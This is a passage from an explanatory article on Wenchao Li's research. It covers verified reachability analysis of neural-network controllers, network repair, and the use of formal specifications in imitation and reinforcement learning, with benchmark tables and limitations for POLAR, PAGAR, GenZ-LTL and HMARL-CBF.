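| Quadrotor | 529 s | Unsound | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unsound" means that CORA's computed set left out some simulated runs, so it was not an over-approximation. CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on docking and attitude control, although Wang and colleagues claim the best efficiency for POLAR-Express in their abstract. They also chose the settings for every tool, and the other tools' developers might have got better results.

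### What a proof covers

The group proved for both versions of POLAR that the computed set contains the system's actual state at every moment up to the time limit, whichever starting state it came from. As with the elevator, the proof applies only to the model and the property as written.

The models in these tests include no disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and no sensor noise. An engineer can cover uncertainty about the drone's initial position by widening the starting set, but the proof does not cover a gust halfway through the flight. Nor does a proof that the drone reaches its target at step 50 cover step 51. Users also depend on the software as well as the theorem behind it, as CORA's failure on the quadrotor shows.

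### The "state-of-the-art" claim

On its *Publications* list, the laboratory calls POLAR-Express "the state-of-the-art tool" for this kind of analysis. That was reasonable in 2023, given the tool's results on the 30 tasks, but it is harder to defend now.

The best independent check is ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their own tools on shared benchmarks. POLAR took part as a newcomer in 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, 2022), but neither it nor POLAR-Express was entered in the next four years. The other tools have since improved. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. One is a quadrotor task that matches POLAR's in number of state variables, network size and starting range. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool, took 3,466 seconds and had to split the starting set into 1,024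 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

CORA's 33 seconds and POLAR-Express's 529 were measured on different computers, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Still, CORA gave an unsound answer on the quadrotor in 2023 but now handles a very similar task quickly. Sasaki and colleagues, who include developers of all four tools, found almost the same set of solved tasks as in 2025 and expressly avoid ranking the entries. The evidence supports calling POLAR-Express a leading tool of 2023. To claim more, the laboratory would have to compare it with current versions of the competing tools.

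All these tools still work only on small networks. None of the competition's controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The competition's docking task remains unsolved. In that task, the spacecraft can start anywhere in a square 36 units wide and at a range of velocities. POLAR-Express verified a docking task with a smaller network, a square 2 units wide and a single starting velocity.

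### Repairing a network

Retraining a faulty network may remove the fault but can also change the network's behaviour elsewhere. In 2022 Li and his student Feisi Fu published a repair method for ReLU networks that is sound, meaning the repaired network no longer has the fault, and complete, meaning the method always finds a repair if one exists. It also guarantees that the change is minimal and local, which protects the network's behaviour on other inputs.

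REGLO, which Fu and Li published in 2024 with a group including Zhu, Chen and Huang, repairs a different kind of fault, a lack of global robustness. A network is globally robust if a small change to any input in a chosen region never changes the output by more than a set amount. Both methods give guarantees about the network alone. If the network controls a machine, an engineer must recompute the reachable set after the repair, because the effects of even small changes in the control action can add up over many steps.

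## Learning experiments that combine specifications with data

POLAR and similar tools check a controller after training. Li and his students have also used specifications while training policies. A policy is the rule a learning agent uses to pick an action in each situation, and a neural-network controller is one example.

In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a score set by the designer. A self-driving car might gain points for progress and lose them for leaving its lane. In imitation learning, the agent trains on demonstrations by an expert, such as recordings of a human driver. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward the expert seems to pursue, and the agent can then train a policy on that reward.

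### Li's case for specifications

Li's CAREER award, number 2340776, supports the project "Specification-Guided Imitation Learning". The Dependable Computing Laboratory (2024) announced it on 21 February 2024. Li told Stanton that demonstrations show how a task can be done, while specifications define what the task entails. He expects learning from both to be far more effective than learning from demonstrations alone.

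Li argues that a program that sees only good driving has no examples of what to avoid, and that collecting them could mean "crashing an expensive vehicle hundreds of times". An expert can write down a safety rule much more cheaply. In the abstract for Boston University's *CAREER* award, he adds that specifications can give structure to learning. Suppose a robot must fetch a key and then open a door. A reward built on an automaton, a small state machine that records progress, can credit the robot for doing these in the right order. An ordinary reward cannot easily do this because it depends only on the current state and action.

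Li told Kleber, in *Professor Wenchao Li Earns NSF CAREER Award*, that he hopes the project will produce AI systems "better aligned with users' intents" and safer autonomous systems, such as vehicles and robots. He does not discuss extreme risks from AI or AI regulation in the project's abstract, in his remarks to Stanton and Kleber, or in another university article about the award, The Brink's *Six BU Researchers Win Prestigious Early-Career Award to Advance Their Work*.

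### Learning from counterexamples

Li and his student Weichao Zhou had tried the idea years before the award. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), they added model checking to apprenticeship learning, a form of imitation learning that uses inverse reinforcement learning. They presented the method at a verification conference in 2018.

Their first example is an agent that crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe. At each step it has a 20% chance of moving at random. The expert's own policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, yet all 10,000 demonstrations were safe. Zhou and Li presumably kept only the successful runs, as a human teacher might, because so many safe runs could not happen by luck. The agent learned where the goal was but not which cells to avoid, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

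The remedy starts with a specification that limits this probability, written in a temporal logic for systems with random behaviour:

P≤p\* [true U≤64 unsafe]

It requires the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps to be at most p\*. The program infers a reward from the demonstrations, trains a policy on it and has a model checker compute the policy's risk. If the risk is too high, the checker returns a counterexample, which in this case is a set of bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than p\*. The program then looks for a new reward that maximizes

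k · (expert − learned policy) + (1 − k) · (safe policy − counterexample)

Each name stands for the total reward the behaviour would earn. The first difference draws the agent towards the expert, and the second pushes it away from the bad runs. If a policy is unsafe, the program lowers k to give the counterexamples more weight. If the policy is safe, the program stores it and resets k to 1. The final policy had a risk of 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and 4.2% with a limit of 5%. The 4.2% risk was far below the expert's own.

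Zhou and Li proved that the program always ends with a policy that meets the limit, provided the user supplies a safe one at the start. However, the result may be no better than that starting policy, which could be safe but useless, such as one that never moves the agent out of its first cell in the grid.

A second test shows the trade-off made for safety. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was too far to the same side.

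| Policy | Risk of an unsafe state | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall. In a third test, a car had to climb out of a valley without speeding near the edges. With a limit of 50%, it took 55 steps, about as long as without a limit, but with a limit of 20%, it never reached the top in time.

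The step counts come from the simulator, but the risks and the guarantee apply to a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, because they treated the cart's exact dynamics as unknown. The method also slows down quickly as the number of cells grows. One round took about 1.4 seconds for 64 cells and 57 seconds for 4,096, and a real vehicle has far more states.

In 2022, according to the laboratory's *Publications* list, Zhou and Li let designers specify a reward as a program and used demonstrations to infer the best candidate program.

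### Rewards that fit the data but not the task

A basic weakness of inverse reinforcement learning is that many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Suppose an expert driver always meets a queue of cars at red lights. One reward might give points for stopping at red lights, and another for stopping behind stationary cars. Both fit the data perfectly, but a car trained on the second would drive through a red light on an empty road.

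Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. In symbols, if U(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, then

U(unacceptable π) < the lowest U(π) of any acceptable π

A policy need not be optimal to be acceptable. Since nobody tells the agent which rewards are aligned, the method, PAGAR, keeps a whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations well enough. It looks for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them, by minimizing the worst regret:

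regret = best possible total reward − the policy's total reward

In the driving example, suppose the best possible score is 10 under either reward. A car that stops only for lights might score 10 under the first reward and 2 under the second, so its worst regret is 8. A car that stops only behind other cars might score 2 under the first and 10 under the second, so its worst regret is also 8. A car that stops for both might score 9 under each reward, with a worst regret of 1, so PAGAR would prefer it.

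The program trains two policies in turn, an antagonist to score as highly as possible under the current reward and a protagonist to match that score. It then changes the reward to widen the gap between their scores, with a penalty if the reward no longer fits the demonstrations. The user keeps the protagonist.

Zhou and Li prove that the result is acceptable under certain conditions. One condition is that the set contains a task-aligned reward, but a user cannot confirm this without already knowing which policies are acceptable. In practice, the user has to adjust how closely a reward must fit the data.

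They first tested PAGAR on small mazes in which objects moved between episodes and the agent saw only the area in front of it. With ten demonstrations, it learned good policies from fewer trials than two standard imitation methods, GAIL and VAIL. It also beat VAIL when both had a single demonstration. PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and a newer method, IQ-Learn, in a harder test where the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent had to learn in others with more obstacles or a different layout.

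PAGAR needed fewer rounds of training to match f-IRL, an existing method, on four simulated walking and running robots. Zhou and Li also added it to RECOIL, a method that learns from recorded data. The average score rose from 113 to 121 for a four-legged robot and from 81 to 93 for a running one, but stayed at 108 for a two-legged walker. Each average covers only four training runs, and RECOIL's score on the running robot varied by about 18 points, so the running robot's gain is uncertain.

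The CAREER award supported this work, but PAGAR uses no formal specification. It makes better use of demonstrations, and its experiments measure performance rather than safety.

### New limits and new tasks

A policy trained for one safety limit may be of little use when the limit changes. Adapting to a new limit is especially hard in offline learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained policies that adapt to different limits without retraining.

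In 2024, Li's group extended offline learning to rules in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for continuous signals. At the 2025 ICLR conference, Zijian Guo, Zhou, Shengao Wang and Li presented a method for limits that may be stricter than any example in the data satisfies. For example, if every recorded trip includes at least five violations and the new limit is two, the agent has no acceptable trip to copy. Their method, a constraint-conditioned actor-critic, takes the limit as an input, so one policy can work for many limits.

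In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to carry out any new task written as an LTL formula without further training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that tracks progress through tasks that may go on forever. Each step through the automaton gives the agent something to reach and a list of things to avoid. For example, ¬green U blue means "reach blue, and stay out of green until then".

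During training, the agent practises single subgoals picked at random, so a long new formula becomes a series of familiar problems. The policy gets one set of distance readings for the target and one for the nearest thing to avoid, instead of a separate set for every colour. An agent that can reach blue while avoiding green can therefore also reach yellow while avoiding magenta, but only if the sensors for all colours behave alike.

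Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four other methods on a grid of letters and on a simulated robot moving among coloured zones. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Letters, simpler | Letters, harder | Zones, simpler | Zones, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
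| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

The simpler formulas came from the DeepLTL paper, and Guo and colleagues wrote the harder ones themselves. GenZ-LTL performed best on both sets, but by a much larger margin on the ones they wrote.

GenZ-LTL can also give up on an impossible subgoal. When a formula allowed the robot to reach either magenta or a spot that was both blue and green, and no blue and green spot existed, the other methods tended to get stuck. GenZ-LTL switched to magenta after a time limit. However, because it chooses one subgoal at a time, it can miss a solution that requires planning ahead.

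On the tasks in the table, GenZ-LTL broke the formula in at most about 1% of runs on average. Endless tasks were harder. In one, the robot had to keep visiting blue and green and never touch yellow or magenta. GenZ-LTL broke this rule in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL. Although training treats the things to avoid as a hard constraint, the network learns to estimate danger from samples, so its measured safety is good but not proven.

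### Average safety and safety at every moment

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) requires every vehicle in a group to stay safe at every moment. Much of safe reinforcement learning limits only the expected total penalty for violations, so a policy can meet the limit and still crash, as long as crashes are rare enough. Li wrote the paper with Cassandras and others at Boston University and MIT.

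Their tool is the control barrier function, a number b that is zero or more whenever the system is safe. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

rate of change of b + α(b) ≥ 0

where α is zero at b = 0 and grows with b. Suppose b is a car's spare distance from an obstacle, in metres, and α(b) is 0.5b per second. With 20 metres to spare, the car may approach at up to 10 metres per second. With 2 metres to spare, it may approach at only 1. The closer it gets, the more slowly it must move, so b never falls below zero.

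The method divides the learning into two levels. At the upper level, each vehicle learns which of five skills to use: cruising, speeding up, yielding, or changing lane to the left or right. At the lower level, it learns to carry out the skill, and at every time step it chooses the steering and acceleration by solving a small optimization problem subject to the barrier conditions. These conditions also apply during training, so the vehicles can learn without crashing.

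Ahmad and colleagues prove that vehicles that start safe and always satisfy the conditions remain safe. Their proof does not establish that a suitable action always exists within the limits of a car's brakes and steering. It also relies on a model of how the vehicle moves, which in the experiments was simpler than the simulator's physics.

The experiments compared four versions of the method with four other learning methods in the MetaDrive traffic simulator. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road.

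| Road layout | Vehicles in training | Best other method | HMARL-CBF, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 48% | 99% |
| Intersection | 30 | 73% | 93–97% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 85% | 98–99% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 75% | 99% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 11% | 98–99% |

HMARL-CBF outperformed the other methods by large margins, but it had a vehicle model and hand-designed skills that they lacked. Larger penalties for unsafe driving did not close the gap. At the bottleneck, the success rate of CoPo, the strongest of the other methods there, fell from 75% to 66% when the penalty was ten times as large.

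Simulations like these are useful for comparing methods because every method faces the same roads and crashes hurt no one. They can also reveal failures that a proof misses when its model is wrong. But simulations cannot establish a crash rate for real traffic, where sensors make mistakes and other drivers do not all follow the same learned policy. Even a 1% failure rate per trip would be far too high on a public road.

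### Formulas with unfamiliar names

*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026), Li's most recent work in this area, gives a different kind of guarantee. The formulas G (a → X b) and G (c → X d) have the same structure, so changing the names in a solution to one gives a solution to the other. Neural networks often fail to recognize this. The paper cites a finding that the performance of large language models on coding tasks can drop by up to 70% after changes that preserve a program's meaning, such as renaming variables.

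They redesigned the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that names cannot affect its reasoning. It makes one copy of the input for each symbol. In the copy for a, the network sees a as "this symbol" and b as "another symbol", and in the copy for b it sees the reverse. The same weights process every copy, and the network combines the results by averaging. Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies, which does not affect an average. Işık and Li prove that for any renaming f and input x, the network M satisfies

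M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

A new symbol requires another copy but no more training. One of their tests was to produce a trace that satisfies a given LTL formula, the reverse of what Li's mining tools did at Berkeley. They compared the design with standard Transformers and with an earlier method that gives symbols random codes. The design did substantially better on symbols it had not seen in training. It also outperformed GPT-5.2 at producing traces, though newer general-purpose models have since overtaken GPT-5.2. The theorem guarantees only consistency, so if the network gets a formula wrong, it will get every renamed version wrong in the same way.

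### When the specification is wrong

Engineers often get specifications wrong, as IBM's figures showed. Guo and colleagues warn that an agent trained to follow a poorly designed specification may behave unsafely. They say users are responsible for designing and checking specifications.

In Zhou and Li's apprenticeship method, the demonstrations convey most of the task, so the specification needs to cover only the dangers that the expert never shows. Their PAGAR method guards against relying on a single wrong reward. Neither method can protect against a danger missing from both the specification and the data. The data may also be unreliable. With Susmit Jha and others, Li has studied how attackers can tamper with training data and how to defend against such attacks.

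An experiment by Ahmad and colleagues suggests how much an incomplete specification can reduce performance. They made the vehicles randomly ignore the rule about road boundaries half of the time. Success fell from 99% to 55% at the bottleneck and from 99% to 60% at the roundabout, but only to 92% at the tollgate. The harm from a missing rule can therefore vary greatly between settings. Mining could suggest some missing rules, but only those that show up in the traces.
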